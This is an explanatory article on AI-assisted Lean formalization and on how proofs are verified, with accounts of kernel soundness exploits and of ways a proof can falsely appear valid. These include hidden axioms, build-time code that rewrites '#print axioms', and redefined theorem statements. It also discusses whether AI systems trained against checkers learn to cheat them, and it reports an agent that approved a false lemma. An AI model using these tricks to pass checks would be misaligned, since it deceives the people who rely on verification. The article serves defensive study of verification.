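The Lean proof of the swap theorem uses `intro`, then `constructor`, then one `exact` for each of the two remaining goals. Each of the four tactics scores −1, but the total is −1 − 1 + min(−1, −1) = −3 because the two branches contribute their minimum rather than their sum. Summing branches would make ten one-line cases look as hard as a single chain of ten steps.

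A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of G. A tree search uses both to decide which states to explore next. The search needs only one tactic that works at each state, but if that tactic splits the state into branches, the search has to close every branch.

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib's human-written proofs. In the main phase, it learned from its own attempts. This required far more problems than people had ever formalized, so a language model based on Google's Gemini translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.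 The training system chose at random which of the two it would attempt. Only the test problems needed to match their originals, and people formalized those by hand.

The main phase of AlphaProof's training used about 80,000 TPU-days of computation, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more search.

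Raising the search budget from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem also increased AlphaProof's solve rate by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. For problems still unsolved, AlphaProof generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. This added another 15 points but could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, after days of computation. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score.

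### Teams of agents

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved in Lean all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. These systems are agents, which call Lean and other tools and use the results to choose their next step. AxiomProver and another agent, Harmonic's Aristotle, have also formalized solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

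A proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem also requires coordination among agents. In its announcement of the September 2026 formalization, Anthropic says that Claude's initial attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements connected by Lean proofs.

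An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can prove that it follows from several smaller ones. Lean checks that step immediately, treating the smaller statements as unproved placeholders, and other agents start proving them. Prove2Me keeps each statement and each proof in a separate file, so dozens of agents can work at once without editing the same text.

The successful run lasted from August 7 to 17, 2026, and used about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it produced 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally set priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. The agents followed a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project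 at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, points out in *FLT* (2026), on his Xena Project blog, that this argument covers only prime exponents from 17 up. An earlier formalization by people covers the smaller ones.

Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. A false intermediate statement could not have produced a false theorem, because no agent could have completed its proof, but it could have wasted days of work. On the last morning, an agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma. It had argued that a certain case was fine, but another agent had computed the case and found a counterexample.

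At 10 pm on August 17, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The platform had checked each proof only against the statements of the smaller theorems it used. If one agent had derived A from B and another had derived B from A, both steps would have passed, although neither theorem had a proof. One agent therefore told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every proof outside the platform, and a day later built them all as one Lean project, which rules out circular proofs. The build would also have failed if the theorem had used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

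The finished text is hard to maintain or reuse. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude estimated that two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma occurs in more than 300 files. A later update of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the main proof files, and most of those needed individual repair. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

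Anthropic repeated this in November without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, each in an isolated sandbox with no internet access. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third of the original's output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long. The task was easier than starting from nothing because the agents received 59 intermediate milestones to prove along with the theorem, the definitions these used, and 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved.

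In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), notes that the company has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. He also warns that nobody has yet systematically tested what the Lean code in the other papers establishes.

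### Why a successful build is not enough

Building a Lean project compiles all its files, and Lean normally passes every proof to the kernel during compilation. Even with a faultless kernel, a project can build without errors when its main theorem has no proof.

The simplest way is a placeholder. Authors write `sorry` for a proof they haven't supplied yet, and Lean compiles the following line with only a warning:

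```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

An author can fill a gap in a Lean proof with `sorry`, which produces a warning that is easy to overlook among tens of thousands of files. The author can also declare the missing fact as an axiom, which produces no warning, or use `native_decide`, the compiled form of `decide`, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The command `#print axioms` normally exposes all three, because even `sorry` uses a special axiom.

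Code that runs during the build is harder to guard against. Tactics are programs, and an author can write new ones in the same files as the proof. Lean runs them while compiling, with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. This code could delete files, add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, or replace `#print axioms` with a command that always prints a harmless-looking list of axioms.

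The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, written by someone who wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category as a precaution. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But a training loop rewards any output that passes its acceptance test, so a model trained with a weak test could learn to cheat.

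In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the proofs that developers of three leading AI provers had released. Their software lists the axioms each proof uses and checks for banned tactics and vacuous problems, such as those whose assumptions can never all be true. It also scores how closely each formal statement matches the original wording.

For two of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, the audit covered 635 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems:

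| Prover | Proofs audited | Passed if the compiler is trusted | Passed with the standard axioms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |

None of the proofs contained `sorry`, and the eleven exceptions were exactly the ones that used `native_decide`. The developers of the third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had released files described as proofs that were only the benchmark's problem statements with `sorry` after each one, so nobody could audit that system's results from the release. The audit found no cheating in the proofs it could examine. The statements were a larger problem. The automatic score flagged 15.2% of those on DeepSeek's test problems as mismatched. Human experts had found a similar rate in an earlier study, but that doesn't show that both methods flagged the same problems.

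### Four questions for a Lean proof

In his November 2026 post, Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a Lean repository proves a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote it. A different tool or procedure helps with each:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A person reads a short, separate file containing only the statement |
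| Does the code compile? | Someone builds it in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A comparison tool matches the theorem with the separate file, and an axiom check rules out extra assumptions |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers examine an exported copy |

No program can settle whether the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, so a person has to check. Putting the statement in a separate file reduces how much that person has to read. The file should import only a library that people have already reviewed, such as Mathlib. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

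When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, he put it in a sandbox in case the code did something destructive, and soon ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He compiled the proof on that machine, and the build took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's.

The answer can change with the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied similar questions to 26 small Lean files behind claims on its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release. Eight theorems in the other files now listed `Classical.choice` among their axioms, which the website's pages did not mention. In a one-line example on the site, this happened because Lean 4.36.0 automatically picked a different library proof of the same minor fact.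 The theorem's meaning hadn't changed, but a published list of axioms is reproducible only if it names the Lean version.

**Does it prove that statement?** A theorem's name is poor evidence, as this complete Lean file shows:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

A purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis can compile, use no axioms, and pass every correct checker, but still be flawed because its author has redefined the hypothesis as the proposition `True`.

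Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for catching such substitutions. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the user supplies a "challenge" file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a "solution" file from the untrusted author. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports both files as data. It then checks that the listed theorems have the same statements in both files, including every definition those statements depend on, and that the solution uses only the permitted axioms. Finally, it rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Given a challenge file with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, comparator would reject the two-line file above.

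SafeVerify, an earlier tool, similarly compares two files that the user has already compiled, and resubmits the solution's declarations to the kernel. Both tools are safer than reading the output of `#print axioms` during the build, because a submitted program cannot alter what they report.

To determine whether a proof is valid, independent checkers examine an export, which contains the theorem's proof term and every definition and lemma it uses, written out as plain data. The export includes no tactics or other code to run, so a hostile program in the source files can't interfere with a checker that reads it. Lean has automated this check since version 4.35.0 with the command `lake check`, as its chief architect explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). With the option `--paranoid`, the command runs four additional kernels and a version of the official one that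 stops if it detects corrupted memory.

The Fermat proof passed these tests. Comparator confirmed the statement and the axioms and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Anthropic also ran nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, with small modifications for speed. Buzzard ran comparator himself and got the same result.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and an uncommented Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no paper setting out the argument. Nobody could referee this in the usual way, so the case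 for the proof rested on machine checking.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), announcing "full confidence" in the proof and declaring all four of Buzzard's criteria satisfied. Dozens of people had compiled the library by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks and published the results and logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which gives the status of the checks at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

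Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, so Claude took part in both writing and checking the proof. Readers don't have to rely on Claude's report, though, because Sutherland's page provides the 7.7-gigabyte compressed export, the commands for rechecking it, and hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file.

The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. It states that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Because Mathlib's contributors wrote this definition independently of the proof, Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to make the proof work. They could still have supplied an altered copy of Mathlib, so Sutherland compared the supplied copy's 8,322 compiled files with the official ones and found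 them byte-for-byte identical.

All 175,187 modules (Lean's term for its source files) compiled without errors under Lean 4.33.1. Maier reports that a second build, in a sandbox without network access, later produced an identical export. This ruled out the possibility that something on the original machine had affected the result.

To check that the code proves Mathlib's statement, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. It contains the Riemann hypothesis and the library's four other main theorems, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The statements matched in both Comparator and a separate comparison program built into the checker con-leche. The five theorems depend only on the axioms `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

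Most of the computation went into checking the proof itself. Con-leche and con-ron, two of the checkers in the table, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. The results combine Sutherland's records from November 20 with Maier's account of the morning of November 22:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, through `leanchecker` | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC, November 20 |
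| lean4lean | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC, November 20 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version | Full export | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Full export | Accepted | Finished by November 22 |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | No verdict yet | Still running on November 22 |
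| Comparator | Statements, axioms and full proof | Statements and axioms passed | Kernel stage still running on November 22 |

Some of the checkers did not accept the proof immediately. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five modules that contain long calculations, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the export because they didn't support one of its inductive types. No checker rejected the proof, which would have meant finding a faulty step.

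The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier said a day later that the kernel had checked every compiled module but was still checking the export. This discrepancy has little bearing on whether the proof is correct, since nanoda, con-leche and con-ron had each accepted the entire export. Buzzard nevertheless said he was waiting for the comparator run to finish. Meanwhile, volunteers had combined the new proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the combined result had passed a full comparator run.

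Checking this proof took a large computer but little human effort for such an important result. The unpacked export takes up 61.6 gigabytes, about ten times as much as Mathlib's, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for rerunning the full comparison. Lean's official kernels take far longer than con-leche, partly because they use a single thread.

Projects are already becoming too large for these methods. De Moura wrote in October that one Lean repository, for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, exceeded 50 million lines, and that people were proposing libraries of more than a billion. At the Riemann proof's ratio of export size to lines of code, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says the current approach to external checking does not scale to that size, and that Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and checkers that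 can recheck only what has changed.

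## Errors in proof checkers, and proofs that a checker is sound

Volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several checkers because any one of them might contain a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People who hunt for such bugs usually try to prove `False`, since every other statement follows from it.

Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, mostly for speed. They added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections (expressions that take one field out of a structure), and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. Few people found any until 2026, when, Breitner recalls, AI models became very good at finding them.

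### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof checker Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

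The fault lay in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, such as this type of trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

`Tree` is nested because it occurs inside `List`, which is an inductive type. To check the definition, the kernel makes a copy of `List` that holds only trees and treats `Tree` and the copy as two types defined together. Some types have a phantom parameter, which appears in none of the constructors' fields. For example, a type of measurements might have a unit as a parameter but store only a number. When the kernel copied such a type, the phantom argument disappeared from the copy, so the kernel never checked it. An author could put a badly typed expression there and eventually derive `False`.

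An author would be very unlikely to do this by accident, because Lean's elaborator does check those arguments and reports an error. Triggering the fault required a metaprogram, a program that runs during compilation, to pass the declaration directly to the kernel. Comparator would not have caught the problem, because the bad declaration survives export and comparator then passes it to the same kernel.

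Nanoda did check the phantom argument, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection records the name of the structure it takes a field from, and older versions of nanoda did not check that name. The false proof put an expression that old nanoda accepted into the one position that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. In the notes for the patched version, 4.32.2, Lean (2026) therefore urges anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

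Two unrelated bugs were open at nearly the same time and fitted together, which seems a remarkable coincidence. Kumar believes the timing was accidental but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had just become available.

### The bugs that followed

Six days before Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 classify three of the six as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a fix for a possible one. The other two corrected mistakes with no known effect on soundness. On August 24, de Moura published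 a second postmortem, which covered the whole bug hunt.

| Soundness fault | Found by | First fixed release | Could a false proof get past comparator with Lean's kernel alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variables in the hidden value of an `opaque` definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1, July 22 | No |
| Unchecked phantom arguments in nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar; reported by Kiran Gopinathan | 4.32.2, July 28 | Yes |
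| Failure to recognize that some types may belong to `Prop` | Daniel Selsam, with an OpenAI system | 4.33.0, August 10 | Yes |
| An error in Lean's module system | Daniel Selsam, with an OpenAI system | 4.33.0, August 10 | No |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | Daniel Selsam, with an OpenAI system | 4.33.0, August 10 | No |

The last column matters more than the number of bugs. Hulin's bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1, such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator already guards against such programs. The two faults marked "yes" are more serious because they remain in the exported data.

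Breitner remembers a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Tristan Stérin used AI to look for proofs of `False` in Rocq and Lean.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault in Lean outside the kernel. The security firm found it while trying out a new code-review procedure with GPT-5.6. Lean's function for extracting part of a string has a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code for speed. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove one result, and `native_decide`, which uses the compiled code, could prove a contradictory one. From that contradiction, any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows in a few lines.

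This fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. A reader could have spotted the bogus proof without knowing anything about strings, because `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom for the compiled computation, which it did not do for proofs that exploited the kernel bugs.

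One proposed response was to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could submit a declaration like the one in the Collatz proof. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly, or alter the computer's memory, without using the elaborator. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations from any source.

### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the trouble came from the design of proof assistants that use proof terms, which tend to build powerful features into the kernel. Lean's bug involved nested inductive types, and several soundness bugs in Rocq involved pattern matching in recursive functions. In set theory, or in the simple type theory of HOL Light, one derives such features from a few starting principles.

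Inductive definitions show how this works. A definition of the natural numbers corresponds to an operator F that takes a set of numbers X and returns another set:

```
F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 1 : n in X}
```

Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and so on. F is monotone, meaning that enlarging X never removes anything from F(X). Every monotone operator on the subsets of a set has a least fixed point, the smallest set it leaves unchanged. Here that set contains exactly the natural numbers, and induction holds because it is the smallest such set. Defining a recursive function takes more work. One starts with a well-founded relation, which has no infinite descending chains, and proves by induction along it that the function exists.

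Isabelle does all of this outside its kernel. A programming mistake in the construction makes some proof fail, but it cannot make the logic inconsistent, because the construction adds no axioms. Paulson calls the alternative, postulating what we want, "theft", after Bertrand Russell's remark that it has the advantages of theft over honest toil.

Paulson also considers stored proof terms a waste of memory, because Milner's protected theorem type made them unnecessary half a century ago. Their supposed benefit is independent checking, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. One such checker, Nanoda, had recently failed to catch one.

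De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but bears on both complaints. Nanoda caught all the kernel mistakes that Selsam's search turned up. One of these, the failure to recognize types that may belong to `Prop`, also affected comparator, where a second checker would have caught it. This answers Paulson only in part, because people found these mistakes by searching for bugs, and nanoda had not exposed a false theorem that anyone had presented as genuine.

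De Moura also favors proof terms because they allow isolation. A kernel can run in its own process, separate from the untrusted program that produced the proof, and receive only data. An LCF-style theorem, by contrast, is trustworthy only inside the running program that created it. This limitation hardly mattered when the worst threat was a user's own buggy tactic, but it matters much more when the proof comes with code from an untrusted author.

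The evidence from 2026 supports Paulson on kernel size. HOL Light's kernel has no nested inductive types, so it cannot mishandle them. But a small kernel alone does not guarantee soundness. Peano Lab stresses that neither design is automatically sound, and Paulson readily admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

Proof terms don't require built-in rules for inductive types, though, and Breitner has since done some of the work of constructing these types in Lean. A tool he announced on August 17, lean-inductive-models, constructs any inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with one element, dependent pairs and the natural numbers. It also proves that the constructed type obeys the expected rules. The recursor's rules hold by computation for a built-in type, but for a constructed type they are theorems that a proof has to cite when it needs them.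 This drawback may be the technical reason Paulson suspected for building such features in. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on how its faults relate to those of the first. The chance that both accept a false proof is:

```
P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)
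```

Suppose two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and both are given a million false proofs. The first checker accepts 1,000 of them. If the second checker's faults are independent of the first's, it accepts about one of those 1,000, so the pair accepts about a thousandth as many false proofs as either checker alone. But if a fifth of the 1,000 were accepted because of a fault that both checkers share, the second checker also accepts those 200, and the pair accepts about a fifth as many as either checker alone. A third checker with the same fault would accept all 200 too.

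Shared faults between checkers are a real problem for Lean. Carneiro ported lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so lean4lean had the same bug that the Collatz proof exploited. Running both programs on that proof would not have given two independent checks.

The Collatz proof also shows why probabilities can mislead here. The faults in Lean's kernel and nanoda were unrelated, so a randomly wrong proof would almost never have hit both, but this proof wasn't random. If a determined attacker needs 100 days to find a usable fault in each of two checkers, finding both takes 200 days, not the 10,000 that multiplying would give. The attacker also needs the two faults to work together in a single proof and to remain unfixed at the same time. Each additional checker therefore adds to the attacker's work, whereas it would multiply the protection against independent random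 errors.

The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner announced in January 2026, gives some measure of how often checkers share faults. Its test suite includes 97 invalid proofs. In the round under way in late November, nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one of them. Those that accepted none include nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and the official kernel.

Six of the nine programs wrongly accepted the same invalid proof. Each of the six wrongly accepted between two and six of the 97 tests. If their errors had been scattered at random, the chance that all six would wrongly accept the same test would have been about one in six million. Some of the six are evidently variants of each other, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, which partly explains the overlap. Some tests are also harder than others, and different programmers tend to overlook the same difficult case.

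A perfect score in the Lean Kernel Arena shows only that a checker handles the faults someone thought to test. Lean's developers added tests for the Collatz exploit after they learned of it. As Carneiro observes, soundness bugs generally occur where testing is thin because the developer never considered that the error was possible.

### Whether AI systems exploit faults unasked

Whether random errors or deliberate attacks are the better model depends on what AI systems do when nobody has asked them to cheat. The evidence is limited and mixed. De Moura wrote in March 2026 that AI systems in training sometimes try to exploit a checker. Breitner wrote in December that he had seen no unprompted attempt on Lean, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky.

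These statements can both be true. Training can reinforce even a rare exploit, and few people outside the developing company see what a model tries during training. Breitner's experience more likely reflects the agents that people use to write and publish proofs. Successful exploits also go unnoticed by their nature, so not having seen any is only limited reassurance.

There is much less doubt that AI systems can find such faults when asked, since Hulin, Selsam and Trail of Bits all found theirs with AI help. Even for the Collatz proof, which people knew involved a model, there is no clear evidence that the model cheated without being told to.

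Two specialists in formal methods have a public $256 bet on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Both specialists expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems, but they disagree about how long a deception would go unnoticed.

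The optimist argues that exploits are brittle, because a proof that gets past the kernel can still behave strangely under other tools. For example, writing the Collatz proof's bad declaration as ordinary source code produces an error from the elaborator. The pessimist replies, in effect, that models are improving quickly and that training on Lean rewards them for fooling it. The Collatz proof would not have won the bet, because reviewers, including AI systems, could see that it was cheating. But nobody believed that proof to begin with. People would be less suspicious of a false proof of something most mathematicians expect to be true, particularly if the exploit were in ten million lines of otherwise sound code.

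### Proving a checker sound

A proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem would protect equally well against accidents and attacks. Carneiro's lean4lean project has pursued such a proof for several years. Lean4lean is a checker written in Lean, so Lean can also be used to prove things about it. The project requires a formal definition of Lean's type theory, proofs about that theory, and a proof that the program follows it. This work has already exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel. But in the published version, the largest missing piece was the theory of inductive types, the area where the Collatz bug occurred. De Moura believes that finishing that part would have revealed the bug.

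After the Collatz episode, Breitner did not want to wait, and on July 30 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. In what follows, [e] is the set that a Lean expression e stands for. Whenever the program concluded that e has type t, it also had to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. Whenever it concluded that e and e′ are definitionally equal, it had to prove that [e] = [e′]. This would have verified each proof the program accepted, but it would not have shown anything about the program in general.

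The experiment handled a sizable part of Mathlib but was too slow, because it had to build and keep large set-theoretic statements and repeat checks that an ordinary checker can skip. For example, knowing that a function application stands for a member of some set doesn't establish that the argument belongs to the function's domain, so the program had to work that out again before each reduction.

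Con-leche avoids those drawbacks by relying on a proof about the whole program that was completed in advance. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura puts it, the theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the full list of definitions, axioms and theorems that the checker has accepted. A model assigns a set to each type, and a member of that set to each term of the type, so that all of Lean's rules hold.

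In Carneiro's model of Lean's logic, which con-leche's proof follows, a false proposition stands for the empty set and a true one for a set with one member. This fits proof irrelevance, since a one-member set cannot contain two different proofs. An implication stands for a set of functions. For example, the swap theorem, p ∧ q → q ∧ p, stands for the set of functions from [p ∧ q] to [q ∧ p]. If p and q are both true, each of these sets has one member, so there is exactly one function from the first to the second. If either p or q is false, [p ∧ q] is empty, and the only function is the one with no inputs. The implication therefore stands for a one-member set in every case, so it is true in the model.

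`False` has no constructors and stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted an environment containing a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which is impossible. So no environment that con-leche accepts contains a proof of `False`, however the author produced it. For the same reason, con-leche cannot accept an environment that declares a false axiom such as `axiom oops : False`, because nothing in a model could correspond to it.

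The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche will accept every valid proof, and in the Arena it declines to check six of the 150 valid tests. The verification adds no work at run time, so it doesn't slow the checker down. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes.

The theorem describes con-leche's source code as Lean's logic understands it, but what runs is machine code produced by Lean's compiler, with the help of a runtime library. A mismatch between definition and compiled code, like the one that Trail of Bits found in string slicing, is therefore outside the theorem's reach. (Another runtime fault came to light through lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean.)

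Con-ron is meant to reduce this risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation refines con-leche's checking algorithm. This means that if the Rust program accepts a proof, the original algorithm would accept it too, so con-leche's theorem applies. Con-ron depends on the Rust compiler and runtime instead of Lean's. The two compilers are very unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof, so the arithmetic for independent faults is reasonable here. A mistake in the theorem that con-leche and con-ron share would affect both checkers.

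Candle, the checker that Kumar helped write, is a verified version of HOL Light. It is built with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler also has a correctness proof, so Candle's soundness theorem covers the machine code that runs, while con-leche's covers only the source code. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" choice for anyone whose main concern is soundness. HOL Light's logic is much simpler than Lean's, which made Candle's soundness easier to prove but also means that Candle can't check Lean proofs.

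Lean4lean remains valuable even with con-leche in use. Its code closely follows the official C++ kernel, so a proof about Lean4lean would be the closest available substitute for a proof about the kernel itself. This similarity also makes Lean4lean a poor independent check on that kernel. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. By early December, there were rumors that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

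### What the guarantees depend on

Con-leche is guaranteed never to accept a proof of `False` if the set theory behind the model is consistent. No trustworthy proof in Lean can remove this condition. If con-leche can check any derivation in Lean's logic, an unconditional proof in Lean that it never accepts a proof of `False` would also prove that logic consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system this strong can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless. A stronger system could prove the claim without the condition, but the guarantee would then depend on that system being consistent.

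Other verified checkers have the same limitation. MetaRocq, which formalizes Rocq's type theory in Rocq and includes a verified kernel, assumes that computation in that theory always terminates. This assumption implies that Rocq is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it. Candle's soundness proof, written in the proof assistant HOL4, assumes a universe of sets large enough to interpret HOL Light's logic.

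Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added is consistent, a result that Mamino (2026) credits to Benjamin Werner and Carneiro. Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* also proves that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, which concern whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. These sentences include Fermat's Last Theorem and arithmetical equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis. A correct Lean proof of one of them therefore guarantees that a proof exists in the extended set theory, without assuming that either system is consistent. Anyone who accepts that set theory has no further reason to distrust Lean's logic about numbers, although the result does not rule out errors in Lean's software.

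Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so con-leche's guarantee requires the kernel to have been right about that proof. This isn't circular, even though con-leche was built out of distrust of that kernel, because the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on con-leche. Relying on con-leche's own verdict would be circular, since an unsound con-leche might accept a faulty proof of its soundness. The Arena's tests include an export labelled "con-leche", which con-leche accepts in under a minute and a half, but this is a useful test of speed and only very weak evidence of soundness.

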